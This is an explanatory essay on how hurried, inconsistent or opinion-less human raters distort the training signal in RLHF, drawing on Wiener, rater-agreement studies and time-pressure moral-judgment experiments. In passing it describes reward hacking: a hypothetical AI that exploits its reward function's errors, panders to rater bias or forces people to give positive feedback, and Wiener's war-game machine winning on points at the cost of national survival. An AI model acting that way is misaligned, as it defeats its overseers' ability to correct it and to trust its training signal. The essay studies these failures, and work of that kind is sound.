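# When Human Overseers Lack Time to Reflect: Fallible Judgment as a Source of Wrong Values in AI

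## What an overseer is asked for, and why time runs short

Value specification is the task of giving an AI system a goal or standard that matches what people value. It is hard because nobody can write down in advance everything they care about. A hospital can ask for software that gives "helpful" answers to patients' questions about their medicines, but that word does not settle whether the software should mention a frightening side effect that affects one patient in a hundred thousand.

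*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) places most popular techniques for giving AI systems moral values at one of two extremes. Developers either hard-code principles or let the system learn from human feedback without directly stating any moral principle. The paper's example of learning from feedback is large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper favours combining the two approaches.

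The overseer is the person or group whose judgments train the system, or whose approval the system must have before it acts. In the hospital, this might be a pharmacist who reads two draft answers to the same question and picks the better one. Her pick is a training signal, as a star rating, a correction or a refusal of permission would be. She cannot read every draft, so the developers use several thousand of her picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict a score for how much she would like an answer she has never seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the software produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the software so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

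In *33 – RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with a Berkeley doctoral student, Filan (2024) called RLHF one of the main ways developers try to align language models, that is, to make them behave as people want. He added that people had long seen difficulties with it when the models are smarter than the humans giving the feedback.

Suppose the pharmacist has ten seconds to compare each pair of answers and tends to pick the shorter one because she has time to finish reading it. The reward model is trained on her picks without her reasons for them, so it will give short answers high scores. The software will then give short answers to patients she never meets, including those who need a longer one.

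### Wiener's warning

People worried about slow overseers before any of these methods existed. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the author of *Cybernetics*, lectured on the subject in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that machines can produce only what people have put into them and therefore stay open to human correction at any time. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them.

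Wiener allowed that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build. But that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism can no longer prevent anything, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

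Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once they have started it, they must make certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it. His example was a machine that learns to conduct push-button war. It cannot learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity already, so it has to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. In the vocabulary above, the scoring of the war game is the training signal, and the disaster is a failure of value specification.

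Wiener's advice presupposes that people know what they really desire at the moment they start the machine. Often they do not.

### May the system create sub-agents?

Wei Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that an AI with power over the long-term future would need answers to most of the open problems of philosophy. It would need a moral theory to know what is worth bringing about, and moral theory seems to depend on the philosophy of mind and of consciousness. Dai saw three options for the AI's builders. They could solve the problems first and code in the solutions, program the AI to consult the minds of human philosophers without understanding how those philosophers solve problems, or work out what doing philosophy consists of and program that.

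A more everyday case came up in the discussion under the post. An AI system could do its job more efficiently by creating many sub-agents (subordinate programs that each take on part of the work) and training them through reinforcement, with negative feedback whenever they do badly. The overseer must decide whether to allow this, but she does not know whether negative feedback harms the sub-agents in anything like the way pain harms an animal.

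Her doubt is reasonable. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) drew parallels between reinforcement learning in computers and learning from reward and punishment in animal brains, and argued that the artificial learners of the time had very small but nonzero ethical importance. Across enough sub-agents, that importance could add up to something large. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Reading both papers would help an overseer understand her problem better, but it wouldn't tell her what to answer.

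The commenter who raised the case was interested in the losses such doubt causes. While the system and the overseer are both unsure what the overseer values, the system can avoid the doubtful action and forgo whatever the sub-agents would have achieved, or it can ask and wait. Everyday work raises many moral questions, and a system that asks about each of them is delayed every time. Overseers with complicated or uncertain ethical views therefore lose the most, and a rival with crude views, who loses very little, gains an unwelcome advantage in a competitive market.

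Another participant thought the burden would be slight, and argued that it depends on how many distinct questions there are and how far the system can generalise from each answer. In this participant's view, even a billion questions would be manageable, though answering them would become a significant human occupation. For the choices open to people at the time, a dozen or so answers would secure well over 99 per cent of what the participant cared about. The overseer also need not examine everything. If she checks a project with probability *p*, and a check takes *c* times the resources of the project itself, the expected overhead is *p* × *c*. If she checks one project in 10,000, and each check takes a hundred times the resources of the project, the expected overhead is only 1 per cent.

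The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the number of answers, not their quality. In the cases the overseer doesn't check, the system still has to predict what the overseer would say, as the first commenter objected, and it has nothing firm to predict if the overseer has no view about sub-agents. Generalising widely from a few answers also spreads any mistakes in them. If a dozen answers govern everything the system does, one hurried "yes" about negative feedback could permit millions of sub-agents.

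### Three shortages of time, and a shortage of something else

Sometimes the overseer has too little time for each judgment. She has forty requests in the queue and a minute for each, so she approves the sub-agents without reading anything about whether such programs can suffer. An hour's reading might have changed her mind. The pharmacist with her ten seconds has the same problem, and fewer questions or more colleagues would help them both.

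Sometimes the overseer has too little time before the system acts. Even if she has nothing else to do, the system can create the sub-agents, train them and delete them before she has finished the first page of the request. Wiener's driver has the same problem. Extra staff don't help, because the system has to be made to wait. A rule that the system does nothing until someone approves would work well enough for sub-agents, but badly for a car in traffic or an electricity grid, where doing nothing is itself dangerous.

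Sometimes a person, or a whole society, has had too little time to work out what it values. For example, nobody can quickly settle whether software has moral standing. Dai remarked that philosophers have made slow progress on their problems, even after decades and in some cases centuries of work. Wiener had noticed a related mismatch near the end of his article. Science develops so slowly, he wrote, that fifty years of it are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist who believes that science serves the human ends he cares about needs to keep re-examining that belief, but can do so only in part. Pausing a machine for a few days doesn't help when the reflection needed could take decades or longer.

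All three differ from a lack of capacity. If the system proposes sub-agents of a design that no human could follow, however patiently someone explained it, giving the overseer more time would not help. A rough test is to ask whether the same person, with the same abilities and unlimited time, would eventually understand what she is judging. She probably would with Wiener's machines, but she might not with the models that worried Filan, which are smarter than the people rating them.

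A lack of time can be hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity, and people who agree about the facts may draw the line differently. Dai thought that humans probably could not solve the philosophical problems correctly, with high confidence, until they had become significantly smarter, which means they lack capacity. A commenter on Dai's post replied that the difficulty came largely from outside threats, since without catastrophic risks people could take as much time as necessary or make themselves smarter first. On that view, more time might also let people gain the capacity they lack, so the dispute is about how much time there is.

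### Three faults in an answer

Shortage of time matters because of what it does to the answer. Call the answer that the overseer would give after enough time, information and thought her considered judgment, and write it as *v*, on a scale from 0 (forbid the sub-agents) to 10 (allow them freely). Her hurried answer *r* is then

*r* = *v* + *b* + *e*

where *e* is random error, which varies from one occasion to the next and averages out at zero, and *b* is systematic error, which pushes in the same direction every time. If *n* people with the same considered judgment answer independently, the spread of their average around its expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The systematic part does not shrink at all.

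Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the considered judgment is 3, hurried answers have a standard deviation of 2, and haste raises every answer by 2 points because the system's request describes the benefits first and the overseers stop reading. A hundred overseers will give an average of about 5 with a standard error of only 0.2, so the average will look trustworthy even though it is about 2 points too high.

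Collecting more answers, from more people or from the same person on different days, therefore reduces random error. More answers given under the same conditions don't reduce systematic error, and they make everyone more confident in the mistaken result. Reducing systematic error requires changing those conditions, by giving people more time, supplying the missing information or rewording the request, or comparing fast and slow judgments by the same people and correcting for the difference.

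Training can also make a systematic error worse. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this danger for a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, in which learning fits the system's motivations to its reward function so closely that the system exploits the function's errors and edge cases. If human feedback is part of the reward, the system might force people to give positive feedback. A consistent bias in the overseer's answers is also exploitable, because a system that panders to it gets the reward every time.

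More time will not remove every bias. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection has made at least some human values poor guides to what is actually valuable. They think humanity's moral record gives little reason to suppose that aligning AI with human preferences would prevent catastrophe rather than cause it. If sympathy evolved for creatures with faces and voices, an overseer might still be indifferent to faceless sub-agents after thinking about them for a month.

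The equation also requires that *v* exist. Someone who has never considered whether software can suffer will usually still answer when asked. Her answer may be a non-attitude, which reflects no underlying opinion, or a constructed preference, which she forms on the spot and would have formed differently had the question been worded differently. Averaging such answers gives a precise figure that doesn't estimate any existing view, and a correction for bias has no true value to correct towards. She needs permission to say that she does not know, a system that does not treat her reply as settled policy, and some way of coming to a view.

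The three faults may all give the system the same training signal, a "yes". To tell them apart, someone has to find out whether more time or help would have changed the overseer's answer. Even if it would have, the system might not have learned the better answer. If the overseer changes her mind on Tuesday about an answer that was used in training on Monday, the system won't learn from the revision unless someone collects it and retrains the system.

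Philosophers dispute whether people have "true values" that exist apart from what reflection would produce. Some hold that there is a fact about whether the treatment of sub-agents matters, and that reflection is a way of finding it out. Others hold that reflection creates the answer. The overseer has a problem on either view, because she may have missed the fact or may not yet have done the thinking that would give the system something to learn. The dispute matters more for proposals that define an AI's goal as whatever people would want after reflection, because that definition has to specify which reflection counts. The term "considered judgment" is neutral between the two views.

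## Preference labels given in seconds

Raters in an early experiment that shaped RLHF spent less time on each pair than the ten seconds the pharmacist has in the hospital example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and software that played Atari video games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the training data.

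A few seconds were probably enough for that work, which was easier than judging language. Most people can see which of two simulated robots has come closer to a backflip, and another minute of thought would rarely change their minds.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and a contractor who misplaces one reply can get up to eight of them wrong. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what someone else wanted. For a while they also had to say whether each reply was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about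 how people would use the reply.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. A separate group, whose labels the researchers did not train on, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on an earlier project, reports a similar 72 per cent for its labelers. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs, 80 per cent on the easiest, and 95 per cent where they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72 to 77 per cent. Discussing a case may therefore help more than taking a vote, although discussion also produces agreement when one person gives in.

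Agreement is a poor guide to whether the raters are right. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each rater picks the more popular answer with probability 0.84. Two raters will then agree 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They would agree just as often if the popular answer were one they would all reject after thinking about it.

More recent research datasets suggest that each judgment takes less than half a minute. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median time for the task was 65 minutes, which allows at most 26 seconds per prompt, and less if the 65 minutes include the questionnaire and break that came first. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side and judged them in several ways. The sessions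 averaged 52 minutes and produced 67,821 judgments in total, or about one every 24 seconds per person, including the time spent on the conversations.

These figures are only indirect evidence about labelling for commercial models. Twenty-six seconds is plenty of time to read a one-sentence prompt but not enough to look anything up, and some *PluriHarms* prompts concern nuclear reactors and software vulnerabilities.

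### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison says only which answer someone preferred, whereas the reward model has to give each answer a number. Christiano and colleagues made the conversion with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, the model's probability that a rater prefers A is

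*p* = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

which rearranges to

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If raters split evenly between two responses, the difference between the responses' rewards is zero. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the collected labels as closely as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them unchanged.

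Suppose answer A tells a patient that her medicine is safe, while answer B is longer and mentions the rare side effect. Hurried raters prefer A 60 per cent of the time, but on reflection they would prefer it only 20 per cent of the time. From the hurried labels, the reward model learns a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. The considered judgments would have given ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the learned difference has the wrong sign.

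Collecting more hurried labels doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 0.41. The standard error of the learned difference is about 0.20 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000.

Allowing for careless raters doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person responds at random, because people make some errors however obvious the right choice is. Here, that allowance removes 5 percentage points from each side, leaving 55 for A and 35 for B. The learned difference rises to ln(55/35) = 0.45, slightly further from the truth. The correction assumes that errors are split equally between the two options, so it strengthens whatever lean is left.

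The length of an answer can have an effect this large. When participants in *PRISM-X* chose among four opening replies, each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen. In a Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward of ln(1.57) = 0.45 per 100 characters, which is more than answer A's advantage. Kirk and colleagues also found that models trained on people's earlier ratings wrote opening replies 71 characters longer than models without that training. Longer replies may deserve some of this advantage because they contain more, but the labels don't show how much of it is deserved.

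### What optimisation adds

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger one in the finished system. Ouyang and colleagues trained their system to earn high rewards, less a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. If we ignore their other adjustments, the ideal result of such training multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), where 0.41 is the reward difference that corresponds to a 60 per cent preference for A, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the system would give answer A about 98 per cent of the time.

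Selecting among many candidates has a related effect. Suppose the system drafts 100 answers and delivers the one with the highest rating. A draft's true quality is the score that a considered judgment would give it, and each rating is the true quality plus an independent error. Assume that true quality and error both follow Gaussian distributions with mean 0 across drafts, with variance 1 for quality and *s*² for error.

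The ratings then have variance 1 + *s*². The largest of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2.51, so the winning draft has an expected rating of 2.51 × √(1 + *s*²). On average, true quality accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of any rating and error accounts for the rest. The winner therefore has an expected true quality of 2.51/√(1 + *s*²) and an expected error of 2.51 × *s*²/√(1 + *s*²).

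| Standard deviation of the error, *s* | Expected rating of the winner | Expected true quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

With *s* = 2, the winner appears more than twice as good as the best draft really is, but is actually less than half as good as that draft. Errors that average zero across all drafts are positive on average for the winner, because a draft is more likely to win if somebody overrated it.

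Adding raters removes only part of the error. Suppose the error on each draft has two parts, one with variance 4 that differs between raters and one with variance 1 that all hurried raters share, such as a liking for reassurance. The draft a single rater picks has an expected true quality of 1.02. Averaging the ratings of thousands of people removes the individual part and raises this to 1.77. It would reach 2.51 only if the raters also stopped making the shared error.

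The Gaussian assumption is also optimistic, because under it selection always improves expected true quality. With *s* = 2 and 10,000 drafts instead of 100, the winner's expected true quality rises from 1.12 to 1.72, though its expected error rises to 6.89. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can remove almost all of this benefit. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example, in which about one error in a hundred exceeds 32. The best-rated of 100 drafts would then typically have a rating of about 46, almost all of it error. Its expected true quality would be below 0.1, barely better than that of a draft chosen at random, and would be even lower with a larger pool. A 100-point scale limits how much a person can overrate an answer, but a reward model's output has no such limit.

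### Answers with no opinion behind them

These calculations assume that the rater has a considered judgment and that the hurried answer departs from it. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has hardly checked this. Developers assume that people have preferences about a model's outputs, that the rating task captures them, and that combining many ratings recovers the signal. Other researchers had already disputed the last assumption, arguing that people's values really differ. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the answers are preferences at all.

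Their doubt comes from older work on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude but answered anyway. Later survey researchers attributed such non-attitudes to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a questionnaire offers "I don't know".

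In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct preferences because they have no complete ranking of the options in their minds. They draw on whatever considerations seem relevant at the moment, so they may choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. They may also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which describe the same fact.

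Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about the rater's values, and the researchers would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference carries some information, and they would improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale, and they would improve the task or the screening. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not yet be firm, and is suitable for training.

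To tell the types apart, they propose asking again under conditions that should make no difference.

| Test | What changes between the two answers | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time of asking | Non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording, while the meaning stays the same | Constructed preference |
| Order | The order in which the options appear | Carelessness, or anchoring on what came first |
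| Cross-item | The item, while the underlying value stays the same | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

A rater's temporal consistency, for instance, is the share of repeated items to which she gives the same answer. The researchers suggest counting answers within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as the same. None of the tests will detect when raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

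### The same rater, asked twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repetitions in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's scores for 68,371 chatbot replies, many on controversial or value-laden subjects. Participants scored up to four replies to their opening prompt, using a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and did not show the numerical score.

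The researchers found 683 pairs in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In 136 of them (19.9 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical. The gaps ran from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, including scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers judged only one to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

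These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that 57 per cent of all ratings are non-attitudes. The coding was also a matter of interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which is probably why they coded every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But those scores may be inconsistent because people who score several replies side by side use the slider to rank them, and a stock greeting can be the best reply in one set and the worst in another.

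Their most striking statistic, that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs, needs similar care. They count 683 similar pairs in the main analysis but 43,933 elsewhere, at the same similarity threshold. PRISM's design may explain the difference. Its 8,011 opening prompts, with up to four replies each, could yield about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt but different replies. If the 56.4 per cent comes from the larger pool, much of the reported inconsistency may be people giving different scores to different replies, as they should.

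*PluriHarms* contains no exact repeats, so the researchers used it to test framing. They picked seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and in the other four they judged one prompt to be more harmful. In the equivalent pairs, 16.7 per cent of comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. In the other four, 7.9 per cent of comparisons rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

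Two of the equivalent pairs show the difference between random and systematic error. The first pair is two wordings of a question about how to find weaknesses in a piece of software. About 22 per cent of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between the versions, but they did so in both directions, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Using more raters would average out this kind of error. With the reactor requests, about 24 per cent changed their rating by more than 30 points and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, a gap that would remain however many raters were added. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since a single researcher judged that they were. A follow-up survey also found some sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants.

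### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether any of this affects the labels that developers would use. They grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of inconsistent raters. Age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen such people out in advance.

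The study's details support smaller effects than its headline result, which is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so discarding the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much. For the verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent) reached by panels drawn from all raters, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed 11. The 18.6 per cent figure may come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 verdicts, or 18.7 per cent.

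A reversal of 11 per cent would still matter for a safety system. The consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful than the inconsistent ones did, so inconsistency in this dataset did not behave like noise around a common average.

The consistent raters are not necessarily right. Li and colleagues chose prompts across the full range of harmfulness, so a theme such as self-harm can include both a worried question and an alarming one. A careful rater who scores these far apart will have high variance within the theme, while one who reacts to the subject and gives every prompt 85 will look consistent and strict. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from raters who paid less attention to the details. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

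### Inconsistency and haste

If a rater gives different answers to the same question, at least one answer doesn't express a settled view. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the rater was in a hurry. The person who scored the Kanye West reply at 87 and then at 54 may have answered carelessly both times. He may have thought about it in between and changed his mind, in which case the second score is the better one, and a consistency filter would penalize him for it. Or he may see merit in both views and still see it after a month.

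Consistency is even weaker evidence of reflection. The pharmacist who always picks the shorter answer does so because she is rushed, but her rule is so simple that she would pass the temporal, framing and order tests perfectly.

People can also apply stable general standards inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI systems should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. In the same sessions, participants both scored and ranked four conversations, but the conversation they scored highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8 per cent of trials. Some of the mismatch probably comes from near-ties, since two of the four models had learned from the same pool of ratings. Still, a system trained on the scores would sometimes learn a different favourite from one trained on the rankings.

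Labels alone cannot show whether more time would have changed an answer. More time would rarely change a judgment about backflips, but it might change one about whether a technical request is harmful. Finding out requires asking the same people again with longer to think, as some experiments have done, and the system would learn the better answer only if someone collected it.

### Easy choices and weak preferences

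One objection is that most comparisons aren't like this. Often one answer is plainly better, perhaps because the other is false or ignores the question, and people will say so whether they have three seconds or thirty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many of the judgments used in RLHF probably rest on stable preferences, especially when the answers clearly differ in quality. They worry about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which developers increasingly put to raters. Contractors who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data also preferred its answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin, which fits the more hopeful view.

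Variable choices can also reflect a real preference. Someone who picks A over B 75 per cent of the time may have good reasons on both sides and usually find those for A a little stronger. Bradley–Terry turns this into a modest score difference of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, which seems a fair description of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible. They object to doing the same when people have no preference or when their choices vary with something irrelevant, such as the wording.

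Raters who choose at random weaken the learned preference but cannot reverse it. Suppose 30 per cent of raters have no view about the medicine answers and toss a coin, while the rest reflect and prefer B 80 per cent of the time. Answer A then wins 29 per cent of comparisons, and the learned difference is −0.90, whereas the reflective raters alone would give −1.39. The system still learns to prefer B, but too weakly. The preference can reverse only if raters lean the same way for a bad reason. People without an opinion may well do that if they all rely on the same cue, such as length or a confident tone.

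Defenders of current practice say better statistics could handle this, for example by estimating each rater's reliability separately. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that no single noise model suits both uninformative responses and responses that depend on the wording. The medicine example raises another difficulty, because comparing raters cannot reveal an error they all share.

To check for random answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example this adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise careful deliberation. The contractors who judged backflips in 2017 could already say they were unable to compare two clips, and a rater with half a minute to judge a question about a reactor needs that option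 more than they did.

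## How judgments change when people get more time

The worry about hurried overseers assumes that people would answer differently if they had longer to think. Psychologists have tested this mostly with stories in which someone can save several people by killing one. They call it utilitarian to accept the killing because more people survive, and deontological to reject it because it breaks a moral rule or violates the victim's rights.

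In the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential dual-process theory, a fast emotional reaction produces the deontological answer, and slower, deliberate reasoning can override it and produce the utilitarian one. The theory therefore predicts that people who have to answer at once will give the deontological answer more often.

### Three seconds or three minutes

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this prediction on 67 psychology students in Basel. The students spent a little under half a minute reading each of ten dilemmas, then said whether the proposed act was morally right. About half of them had at most 8 seconds to answer and took less than 3 seconds on average. The rest had to wait 3 minutes before answering.

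Time made a clear difference in only three of the dilemmas. In these, someone has to use force on the victim, and the victim's death is the means of saving the others. In one, for example, a crew member throws a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried students said "no" 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the students who waited. There was no significant difference in the other seven dilemmas.

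A gap of that size would matter for training. If a developer applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the hurried answers, the learned difference would be ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08 in favour of refusing. The slower answers would give ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 in favour of the killing.

It is less clear that reflection caused the change. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 40 students to answer quickly and intuitively and another 40 to take as long as they liked. The first group took 4.5 seconds on average and said "no" to the same three dilemmas 50 per cent of the time. The second took 12.1 seconds and said "no" 32 per cent of the time. Fewer than eight extra seconds had about the same effect as three minutes. Another 34 students spent three minutes on a distraction, then answered intuitively, and said "no" 31 per cent of the time. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought may have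 continued during the distraction, but perhaps the first feeling of alarm faded instead.

The choice of dilemmas may also have enlarged the effect. Suter and Hertwig used only dilemmas that had split a pilot group roughly evenly, because judgments have little room to change when nearly everyone agrees. Most questions an overseer faces probably divide people less evenly.

### Larger samples

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In the hurried group, 48.6 per cent of answers were utilitarian, compared with 45.3 per cent in the delayed group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction.

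The effect of a delay varied between dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody diverts it towards a single workman. Acceptance of diverting it fell from 66 per cent under time pressure to 59 per cent with a delay. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. The theory predicts an especially strong shift towards pushing in this case, but acceptance fell from 25 to 15 per cent. Acceptance rose, as Suter and Hertwig would have expected, only in the lifeboat dilemma, a version of which they had also used. The rise, from 46 to 51 per cent, was borderline significant.

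The 35-second time limit may have been too long. It seems to have included reading time, which was 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma for the Basel students, so slow readers had to rush but quick readers may not have. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive by asking participants to choose between two bowls of jellybeans. Of the hurried participants, 33.8 per cent picked the bowl with more winning beans but worse odds, compared with 18.3 per cent of those who had to wait. But that check used a 7-second limit, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a 35-second one.

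The same participants also made four choices between keeping a small sum of money and giving it to a charity, either within 7 seconds or after a 7-second delay. They gave the money away 44.1 per cent of the time under the time limit and 46.3 per cent after the delay, which was again not a significant difference. Gender mattered more than time. Across this experiment and a smaller companion study, men gave utilitarian answers to the dilemmas 53.0 per cent of the time and women 44.2 per cent. A developer who doubled the time per question but also changed the mix of raters could easily mistake the effect of the new mix for an effect of the extra time.

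All these experiments compare different people, so they can detect only a shift in the average. If more time would move a fifth of participants from "yes" to "no" and another fifth from "no" to "yes", the percentages would stay the same even though two-fifths of the answers had changed. In terms of the equation *r* = *v* + *b* + *e*, the experiments test whether haste adds systematic error *b*, but they provide almost no information about random error *e*.

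In a 2019 study, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer the same moral dilemmas twice. Participants first answered under time pressure while holding a visual pattern in memory, which left little capacity for deliberate thought. They then gave a final answer with no time limit. The two answers mostly agreed, and people who ended with the utilitarian answer had usually started with it. The same method gave a similar result in economic games, where people had 2 to 6 seconds to make a first choice between a generous and a selfish option.

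A drawback of asking people twice is that they may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Their answer may also stay the same because it was right at first, or because they spent the extra time finding reasons for whatever they first felt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people usually do the latter. If he is right, an overseer who makes a mistaken judgment and sleeps on it will usually keep that judgment and find better arguments for it.

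### What response times reveal

Some early support for the dual-process theory came from measuring how long people took to answer, without limiting their time. Utilitarian answers to the more emotional dilemmas took longer, which looked like a sign of reasoning. Christensen and Gomila dispute this in *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026). Their own participants answered on a scale from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). Answers near either end were fast and answers around 4 were slow, whether or not the dilemma involved personal force. Christensen and Gomila conclude that a long response time indicates conflict between the options.

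Developers could use this by recording how long each judgment takes and sending the slow ones to someone with more time. They would still miss the pharmacist's errors, because she picks the shorter answer quickly and feels no conflict about it.

Even a clear effect of time pressure can be hard to interpret. The lecture slides *Evidence for Dual Process Theories* describe a 2014 experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon, who varied the number of lives saved for each person killed. Hurried participants gave fewer utilitarian answers than the others when the killing saved few people, but just as many when it saved the most. This suggests that haste suppresses utilitarian thinking. Gawronski and Beer instead read the data as showing that haste made people more utilitarian, because only the hurried participants responded to the number of lives saved. A developer who wanted to correct hurried labels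 for a new kind of case would have to choose between these readings, because they predict different errors.

### Time to weigh an argument

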